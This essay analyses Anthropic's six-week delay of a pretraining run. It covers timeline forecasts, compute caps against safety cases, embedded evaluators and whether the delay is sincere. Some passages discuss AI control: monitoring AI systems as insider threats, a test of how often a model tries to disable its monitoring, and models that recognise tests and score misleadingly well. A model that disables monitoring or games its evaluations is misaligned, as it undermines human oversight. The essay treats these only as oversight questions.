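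The first of the forecast's three stages is the automation of coding. This stage depends on **effective compute**, the computing power behind an AI model adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. A company that learns to get the same result from half the chips has doubled its effective compute. The forecasters have to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead at first used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in that method. It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the estimated date.

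By August they preferred to start from how much AI already speeds up engineers at frontier companies. They subtract one from the speed-up, so a speed-up of 1.5 times becomes 0.5. They then estimate how quickly that number doubles and extend the curve until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder.

The second stage is about **research taste**, or skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning the right things from them. An AI that codes perfectly but picks poor experiments wastes computing power. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post that adapts the forecasting model, gives the assumed rate of improvement in taste as three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If taste follows a normal distribution, one such year would lift a median researcher to about the best in 700.

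In the third stage, better AI does better research, which produces better AI, and progress accelerates towards superintelligence. Forecasters call this period **takeoff**. To estimate a policy's effect, they can run the forecasting model with and without the policy and compare the dates. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the published delays are medians across a wide range of possibilities.

Forecasts moved a long way during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a single new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought necessary, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

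The larger revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the doubling in speed, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They therefore discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027.

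That date moved later when they added a second condition, that the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Overall, they judged that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Why a late start costs so little

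If those dates are roughly right, the model Anthropic now plans to start pretraining in January may matter less than it seems. It may not be ready for months, so the systems that automate AI research might instead be improved versions of models Anthropic has already pretrained.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) made a version of this argument in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, two days after Amodei's essay. They were discussing a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree not to cross certain limits on **perplexity**, a measure of how badly an AI model predicts text, until they could understand and monitor AI better. Pretraining lowers perplexity, so such a limit would hold back pretraining. Larsen and colleagues welcomed the idea but thought it plausible that a company could already reach a Superhuman AI Researcher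 by giving existing pretrained models only later training. That system could then probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

Anthropic's delay is a much weaker measure than Pachocki's limit. It lasts six weeks, applies to one company, and leaves that company free to train a more capable model afterwards. If a limit across the whole industry might not prevent the automation of AI research, a late start at one company can hardly postpone it much.

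Research that continues during the delay also makes the eventual run better. Anthropic's staff can keep testing algorithms at small scale, with help from the AI models they already have, and then apply everything they have learned to the large run in January. Forecasters call this stock of unused progress an **overhang**. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms triple the value of a given amount of computing power every year. Six weeks of progress would then raise that value by about 13%, so a January run would produce a stronger model than a November run that used the same chips for the same length of time.

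The LessWrong user annawang raised this problem in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), before Anthropic announced its delay. Under annawang's scheme, a company must test each new version of an AI model for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The scheme lets the company keep training the model during the testing, partly because a ban on training would create an algorithmic overhang.

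A delay can still be worthwhile if it creates an overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one, including the methods they prefer, and that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained. Lifland's estimate of a two-to-three-day slowdown already accounts for most of the catching up.

Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It could be higher if some algorithms show their value only in very large training runs. In *Updates from METR report*, a post about the wider prospects for an intelligence explosion, Davidson (2026) argues that if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, a company that could not scale up its training might improve much more slowly. Postponing a run would then also postpone the discoveries that depend on it, and small experiments could not replace them. Davidson notes that METR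 saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, which counts against the idea, but he still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow progress later.

### One delay against a standing rule

Lifland was more impressed by the 14-day waiting period, although it is a third as long. In his group's forecasting model, keeping it in place throughout Anthropic's takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He called this "non-negligible" and also liked the idea of practising the technique.

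But the comparison is uneven, because the delay happens once and the waiting period applies to every new frontier model. A one-off wait of 14 days would slow progress much less than Lifland's figures suggest, and a six-week delay before every pretraining run would slow it by more than two to three days. A waiting period also temporarily keeps researchers from using their newest tool, just when AI is doing more and more of the work, whereas a late pretraining run leaves them with all their current tools.

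The longer waiting period that Amodei wants in law would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) extends the comparison to superintelligence, using the same group's forecasting model.

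| Waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are not longer because researchers spend each wait working with the best AI model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. The size of that gap can be estimated from METR's trend, though METR did not make this calculation either. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an AI model from two weeks ago has a horizon about 8% shorter than today's, and one from 60 days ago about a third shorter. At that pace, losing the newest model for two weeks is an inconvenience.

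The inconvenience grows as progress accelerates. If horizons were doubling every month, the two-week-old model would be 27% behind and the 60-day-old one about 74% behind. The same rule therefore hinders researchers more in the later stages of takeoff, which helps explain why the delays in the table lengthen from left to right.

Häggström estimated the delay from the 14-day wait without a forecasting model. He assumed that Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing would improve during each wait. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate, but found it so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half as long, largely because research continues during the waits.

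Several of Lifland's assumptions also make the waiting period look more effective. He calls it generous to assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's actual rule is narrower, so a company that improved its AI in many small steps might rarely have to wait. Anthropic could also end the experiment just when takeoff made it burdensome.

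Amodei wrote in his September essay, as Gould and Bostock recall, that the risk would fall greatly "if pacing bought us even an extra year or two". A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, and would require the longer rule that Anthropic has not adopted. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. An agency could also lengthen Amodei's waiting period, as Lifland would like. In elifland and romeo (2026), *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted a week before Amodei's essay, Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean favoured combining a compute cap with a deployment lag, because a cap takes effect at once and a lag has more effect in the long run.

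### How firm the estimates are

Lifland says his figures for the longer waiting period have "high uncertainty", and the forecasting model's record supports this. The model missed the speed-up, and when Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason in November, they could not reach strong conclusions. Discarding the runs that didn't match the new evidence makes the remaining runs fit better, but it doesn't correct whatever made the fit poor.

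The new evidence is uncertain too. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic were truly progressing at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

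A disputed assumption about how fast AI research taste improves can move the forecast by more than a year. ronbodkin split research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a small experiment will also work at large scale, which an AI can practise because the answer comes back quickly. The second is judging whether a good test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to measure. In ronbodkin's version of the forecast, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

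However, an error in the forecast date does not carry over directly to the estimated slowdown. Whatever the forecasters have wrong about 2027 affects their forecasts both with and without the six-week delay, so much of the error cancels when they compare the two dates. The estimate of two to three days depends mainly on how much of the progress toward dangerous AI relies on Anthropic's next pretraining run. If all of it did, the slowdown would reach its maximum of about six weeks.

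Amodei's account implies a larger slowdown within that range than Lifland's. He expected continuing research to make up some of the delay but "far from all" of it, whereas Lifland's estimate of two to three days lost out of 42 would mean that research made up about 94%. Amodei knows Anthropic's plans and Lifland doesn't, but Amodei also has reason to present the company's sacrifice as large. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's next pretrained model comes out several weeks late but improvements to earlier models automate AI research nearly on schedule. If automating research requires that next model, the delay could slow progress by weeks, and Lifland's estimate would be much too low.

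### Losing ground and buying time

A delay's effect on a company's lead has to be measured separately from its effect on the date of danger. Suppose that one company would fully automate AI research in June and its nearest rival in September. If the leader loses six full weeks, it gets there in mid-July, having lost almost half its lead and postponed the danger by six weeks. If the leader loses five months instead, the rival gets there first in September, and the danger is postponed by only three months. A company acting alone can't postpone the danger by more than its lead.

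The same example shows that Anthropic could lose customers and influence without moving the date at all, if it is not in front or if another developer is about to catch up. Amodei's remark that the leading companies are only a few months apart therefore suggests both that a six-week delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic and that there is a limit to how much extra time it can give everyone else.

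Lifland cares about the date because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which his group wants to achieve through a pause and an international deal. Three days and six weeks are both tiny compared with many years. Someone who thinks the alignment problem is nearly solved, or that a few weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, would value the six weeks much more.

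Lifland also limited his estimate to a "capabilities delay perspective". Anthropic's stated aims, better security and alignment, do not depend on postponing the automation of AI research. The full six weeks can count toward those aims if Anthropic uses them to finish work it would otherwise have done after the run began.

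## What must Anthropic achieve before training begins?

Anthropic has not published how good its security or alignment has to be before pretraining can start. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei asks only for "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had when it decided on the delay. He doesn't name a test Anthropic has to pass, a level of security it has to reach or a latest start date. Read literally, any improvement on the standard Anthropic had in the autumn would be enough. Amodei presumably wants more than a token improvement, since he left room to extend the delay beyond January, but the company decides how much more.

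The alignment half of the condition is harder to assess than the security half, because nobody can measure a model's alignment before its training has begun. For alignment, Anthropic can improve its methods by January, such as the later training stages that shape a model's behaviour and the monitoring that catches misbehaviour along the way. It can try these on its existing models, but it can only guess how well they will carry over to a more capable one. People can test a data centre's defences before training begins by attacking them.

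Amodei also doesn't say who will decide. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the flotation, most of the directors are elected by a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The filing also shows that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Since April the trust has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The passage on the delay gives the trust no role in approving the start of training, though it could have one, and its approval would carry more weight than the chief executive's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust anyway.

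Leaving the terms of the delay loose has a practical defence. Four weeks before the announcement, Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company pausing alone should define the pause itself, around its own teams and projects. This disrupts less than a definition that several companies have to negotiate, and the company can tighten it with others later. A vague delay may well be worth more than a precise one that never happens. However, Irving was defending a company's freedom to choose what it stops doing. In his version, training resumes if the pause doesn't lead others to pause, which outsiders could check.

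Amodei made a much larger conditional promise in the same essay. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Here too he left the condition undefined, without saying what evidence would change his mind.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic used to have a written rule for roughly this situation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their capabilities were, and set security measures and safeguards for each level. If Anthropic could not put these in place before its models reached the next level, it had to pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The pause would have lasted until the protections were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous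 AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed the commitment and turned some of the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is Security Level 4 on a five-point scale from the research institute RAND, which is roughly enough to keep out most operations by the best state-backed hackers. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The company also began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its safety goals.

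Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, it would fall behind, which would itself be bad for safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the revision wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Many people still got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this.

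Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's statement in November revived the complaint.

The old warning weakens the charge of a broken promise, but it offers little reassurance, because Anthropic had received credit for about two and a half years for a commitment it could always revise. The argument from competition is stronger. If one developer paused indefinitely while less careful ones went ahead, the field might be no safer. Still, a promise to pause matters only when pausing puts the developer at a disadvantage, so that disadvantage is an odd reason to withdraw the promise.

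In November Anthropic chose to hold up a training run because its protections were below the standard it wanted, without waiting for its competitors. This was much of what it had stopped promising to do, and more than its own documents had led people to expect. Mowshowitz had read the October share filing as saying that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise pace its development alone. But the old policy listed required protections that outsiders could hold the company to. There is no such list this time, so Anthropic could start in January with only slightly better security than it had in November without breaking any published rule.

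### The threshold in the securities filing

The safety policy still contains thresholds, including one for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that can replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a comparable cost. Anthropic wrote on 9 November that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that.

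The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because people who work twice as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that the trend would bring further acceleration if it continued.

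Anthropic may count either a doubling it has observed or one it expects, and in November it relied on an expected one. This is sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up on a benchmark, the research behind it is already over. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

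Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR listed forecasts about future models among the things that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating. The public wording of Anthropic's August report was also imprecise about the observed acceleration, putting it at "less than a factor of 2", which could have meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that the factor was 1.97, or 1.5% short of the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

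Anthropic mostly plans to monitor itself more closely at this stage. It aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to look for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. It wants its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes (which pay people to find flaws) combined. None of the measures Zinner describes is a halt in training. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

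Amodei announced the delay 20 days after the filing. He didn't mention the threshold in his passage on the delay, and Anthropic had told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting it. The delay and the filing could easily be connected, though, since a company that expects its next models to speed up its research has good reason to want better protection before it trains them.

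### Safety cases or compute caps?

Amodei wants the law to restrict models in a way that Anthropic's policy no longer does. Under the last of his five principles, government could block a model that had passed a capability threshold if its safety and security had not kept up. A company would probably have to show that they had kept up by making a **safety case**, a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or deploy. Westover (2026) argued against this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog the day Amodei's essay came out. Lifland pointed to the post the next day to explain why his group disagreed with the principle.

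Westover imagines a magic box that can tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He thinks blocking only the deployments that the box flagged would still be a mistake. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company that had never deployed it. He also compares the approach to driving at a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. This is unwise even for a driver who knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. He adds that other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

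Some of these objections don't apply to Amodei's proposal. He would let government block training and internal use as well as releases, and he includes security in the test, so a company with a capable model and poor security could fail. He also wants a waiting period that would apply whether or not anyone had found a danger. The objection that the proposal would slow development too late still applies, because a capability threshold has no effect until a model reaches it.

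Westover's other main argument, which is stronger, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under great pressure to let the work go on. He expects companies to continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He also worries, to a lesser degree, that the approach might pause AI for too long. This is slightly strange, because his preferred measures include cutting the computing power for AI research to zero.

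Lifland still supports mandatory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He thinks government should be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. However, he expects the decisions to be contested and would rather slow AI mainly by other means.

His group's preferred method is a **compute cap**, a limit on the computing power a company may spend on AI research. Larsen and Dean describe how a company would log every job on its chips and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their worked example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers.

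In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this kind of rule unconditional because it applies whatever anyone believes about the risk. Under a conditional rule, such as a capability threshold, one company might have to slow down while another didn't, or the same company might have to slow down one week and not the next. He argues that conditional rules need the same audited records, since a company barred from training a model could do so on chips that nobody is monitoring. The first six weeks of Anthropic's delay are unconditional, but any extension depends on the company's view of its own progress.

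Counting chips is easier than judging safety, but someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define it precisely. They would include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, which would cover a good deal of alignment research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.

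A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also loosens as the company buys more chips. Suppose a cap cut capabilities research from 64% of the total to 15%, and the total doubled every year. Research would have as much computing power as before in a little over two years. One of Westover's suggestions avoids this by fixing the limit at 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026. No version of the cap rewards a company for being careful, but Amodei's thresholds would, because a company would earn permission to continue by doing better safety work.

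Slowing capabilities research may matter less than giving safety research more computing power, according to an economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The paper compares taking that computing power from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that chance to 51% in Gan's baseline. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. This small difference probably comes partly from the model's assumption that the regulator can delay each capability only up to a deadline. The result also depends on safety research turning computing power into safety fairly quickly, which Lifland doubts.

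Neither side has a finished proposal. Less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out. For the next year or so, a cap looks like the better main rule, because auditors could begin counting chips long before anyone learns how to write a convincing safety case. If researchers do learn how, the argument for thresholds becomes much stronger, since a cap would then hold back models that a company could show to be safe.

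### Conditions an outsider could check

Anthropic could have set a security condition that outsiders could check. For example, it could have promised to start training only after an outside team, given a month and an ordinary employee's access, had failed to copy a dummy set of weights out of the training cluster. That test would have a clear result, whereas only Anthropic can say when it has met a condition that the weights be "well enough protected".

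Such a test would be worth running. Westover cites two press reports of outsiders breaking into Anthropic, in one case reportedly in less than 12 hours. But the test would be incomplete, because a foreign intelligence service has more time and money than any hired team. RAND's Level 4 would be a more demanding target, and Anthropic already recommends it to others.

For alignment, Anthropic could retrain an existing model with its new methods and hand it to METR. It could then promise to begin pretraining only if the model tried to disable its monitoring in fewer than, say, one in 1,000 scenarios that Anthropic had never seen. Again, outsiders could check this number, but they can't check whether Anthropic's staff are satisfied with their alignment work.

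The condition that outsiders can check might be the worse guide here. A model that recognises the test may get a misleadingly good score, and a company that has to reach a particular score will be tempted to train for it. Researchers who watch a model at work every day may have a better basis for judging it than any single score would give them. But their opinion can drift when a rival releases something impressive, and nobody outside would know. Outsiders also have to trust the company's idea of good enough, and Mowshowitz thinks that even the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is "woefully inadequate".

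### What embedded evaluators could establish

Evaluators working inside Anthropic could tell outsiders some of what the company's condition for starting training leaves out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator, and the consultancy Accenture.

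The argument for putting evaluators inside a company is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack, in which the problem arose well before there was a final version to test. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument clearly holds for a delay before pretraining, when there is no new model to test and the evidence consists of the company's methods, defences and plans.

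With enough access, evaluators could check whether a large pretraining run had begun before January. They could also examine the new security controls and see whether the staff Anthropic moved to safety teams are doing safety work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds its models and speak directly to employees, so they could ask the people in charge what standard they are applying.

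They could not certify that Anthropic had met its published condition, because the condition is too vague for any result to count as failing it. They also could not establish before training that a model will be well aligned. The science needed for that is missing, as it is for the auditors in Westover's argument, and working on site does not supply it. Anthropic describes their job as assessing and reporting, so the decision to start training remains with the company.

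*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but according to EconoTimes, the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. An assessment of the new security measures would probably need even more redaction than METR's November report on acceleration, because a detailed account of a company's defences would help attackers.

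Payment is another weakness. Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. But it is paying Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). There are also no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Even so, METR could usefully report in January, without revealing any secrets, whether Anthropic wrote down a standard for starting the run before it looked at its results, and whether it then kept to that standard.

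## Is the delay sincere, and could outsiders tell?

Within hours of Amodei's essay, the LessWrong user Archimedes asked whether anyone could know if the delay was **safety-washing**, or presenting an ordinary or self-interested decision as a safety measure. Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would now spend a few weeks on their later training. If so, Anthropic would have had a gap before its next pretraining run anyway, and Amodei was only presenting that gap as a safety measure.

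The comment was one of five under StanislavKrym's post on 30 November and 1 December. None of the five commenters claimed inside knowledge, and five people can't represent the safety community. LessWrong readers vote separately on a comment's quality and on whether they agree with it. In those first hours, Archimedes's comment had 28 points for quality but only 2 for agreement. Readers seem to have thought it raised a good question but were unsure of the answer.

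Three other users gave reasons to believe Amodei. RogerDearnaley, whose comment scored highest, pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Jacob Young replied to Archimedes that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be "an egregious move", and that someone would blow the whistle. Afterimage thought that deceit now would destroy the remaining trust in Anthropic for very little gain. The fifth user, Heather A. Cam, was slightly more afraid of a "fake out" because the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress took office. Most readers who voted on that comment disagreed with it.

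Commenters in the thread raised three explanations: a real safety decision, a gap already in the schedule that was relabelled as a delay, and a response to political or commercial pressure. Rumours about encryption that weekend suggested a fourth, that Anthropic had discovered something it wasn't disclosing. More than one of these can be true. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" to improve security and alignment, which allows for other reasons.

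### A safety decision or a gap in the schedule

If Anthropic delayed the run for safety, it had the chips and data ready to start in November and chose to wait. Its staff would spend the extra weeks on security and alignment, and the company would extend the delay if that work wasn't finished. Anthropic would probably also have taken similar steps earlier, when it had little to gain from publicising them.

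Anthropic was already working to prevent theft of its model weights before Amodei gave that problem as a reason for the delay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April, seven months before the flotation. It had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Restricting traffic is a sensible defence because a thief has to get a very large file of weights out of the cluster.

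Anthropic's record on speed gives less support to Amodei's sincerity. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's estimate that the company's pace of AI development had doubled, alongside Amodei's September call to slow down. Much of that acceleration came before September, so it doesn't prove that he ignored his own advice, but the public had seen little sign of him following it.

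If Archimedes is right, Anthropic had no firm date in November, and it would use the chips and staff to continue training models it had already pretrained. It had models it might have wanted to train further, since it credited its encryption research to unreleased versions of Claude. But the staff transfers fit this explanation badly. Nolan reports that the dozens of people who moved first came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and a company that planned to fill the gap with later training would want more people on reinforcement learning. How much this counts against Archimedes depends on how many people stayed in those teams, which Anthropic hasn't said.

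A mixture of safety and ordinary causes seems more likely than outright relabelling. Large computing projects often slip because chips arrive late, the data need more cleaning, or a small test run goes badly. If the run would have slipped by four weeks anyway, safety would account for only two of the six weeks, yet Amodei could still have written most of his paragraph sincerely.

### Politics, regulators and the flotation

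By late November Anthropic had several reasons to want to look careful. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The Center for AI Safety published its statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading.

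If the delay was a response to this pressure, it should be visible and require little sacrifice, and Anthropic should lose interest in such measures once the pressure eases. The delay was visible. It also required little sacrifice, at least in lost progress towards dangerous capabilities, which Lifland estimates at two to three days. Nobody can yet observe what Anthropic does when the pressure eases.

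It is hard to find a motive that fits Cam's suspicion about Congress. If the run starts in January, Anthropic will begin it just as critical committee chairs gain the power to call witnesses. A company hoping to lull legislators would do better with a delay that lasted into the spring. In the same essay, Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's models. He might prefer helping to write a strict law to waiting for a stricter one, but that is very different from faking a delay.

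The IPO is harder to interpret. If Anthropic had expected the delay to please investors, it could have announced it before 19 November and perhaps sold its shares for more. It had a reason to wait until it had investors' money if it expected them to dislike the delay. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, had complained in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could not be aligned. Amodei's defenders often point out that he was calling for a slowdown before the elections and the IPO, but Karpf's complaint shows that people already expected the IPO.

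According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of news coverage, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay on Monday 30 November, the same day as Anthropic's. It also called for restraint, proposing limits on how smart a superintelligence can become relative to people. The two rivals may well have been responding to the same pressures, and they may also have been frightened by the same things.

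In his response to the essay, Mowshowitz repeated that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic to do the right thing. A delay made under pressure would protect the model's weights just as well as a voluntary one. Anthropic's critics had, after all, been applying pressure to change what the company did. The motive matters more for predicting whether Anthropic would delay again without outside scrutiny.

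### The encryption rumours

Over the weekend before the essay, rumours spread that an AI company could break the encryption that protects much of the internet. The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists the clues: vague social media posts by employees, researchers who said they had seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. Elon Musk then posted that he had heard from a "few people" about an algorithm that could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). RSA-2048 is secure only because nobody can factor a particular kind of 617-digit number in a reasonable time.

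The papers Anthropic published on 30 November were about lattice cryptography. Its security depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and engineers have been adopting it because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical weakness in two of the new standards. Anthropic said this had no practical consequences for today's security systems. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The rumours were right that an AI company had found something about encryption, but wrong about the kind of encryption and the danger.

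Amodei's denial of any incident, or "credible concern" about one, doesn't rule out that this discovery or another one caused the delay. When researchers ask a model to look for weaknesses in encryption and it finds one, nothing has gone wrong, so nobody would call it an incident. He could have been alarmed by what a new model could do and still truthfully denied an incident.

An alarming discovery would probably lead Anthropic to restrict its existing models, consult the government and extend the delay until it had better defences. The company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it did more testing, which is some evidence of restriction. Staff were also worried. Six days before the essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous gap opening between AI's power and people's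 control over it. RogerDearnaley thought the cryptographic results had reached the point where the National Security Agency probably had an opinion about them, which strengthened the case for protecting the weights.

But Anthropic published its encryption papers on the same day as the essay, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep that work secret. There may be some other discovery that it hasn't published. Nobody has produced evidence of one, and no announcement by Anthropic could rule it out, so this explanation deserves little weight until a witness or a document turns up. Even if it were true, the delay might still be a sincere safety decision. A company that sees its models do something alarming and then decides to guard the next one better is acting on safety grounds, even if it isn't fully candid about them.

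### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed at $106.45, up 15.9%, according to ABC News. The flotation had valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, so the day's rise added about $260 billion to its value. Investors may have thought the announcement was insincere, but the rise alone doesn't prove it.

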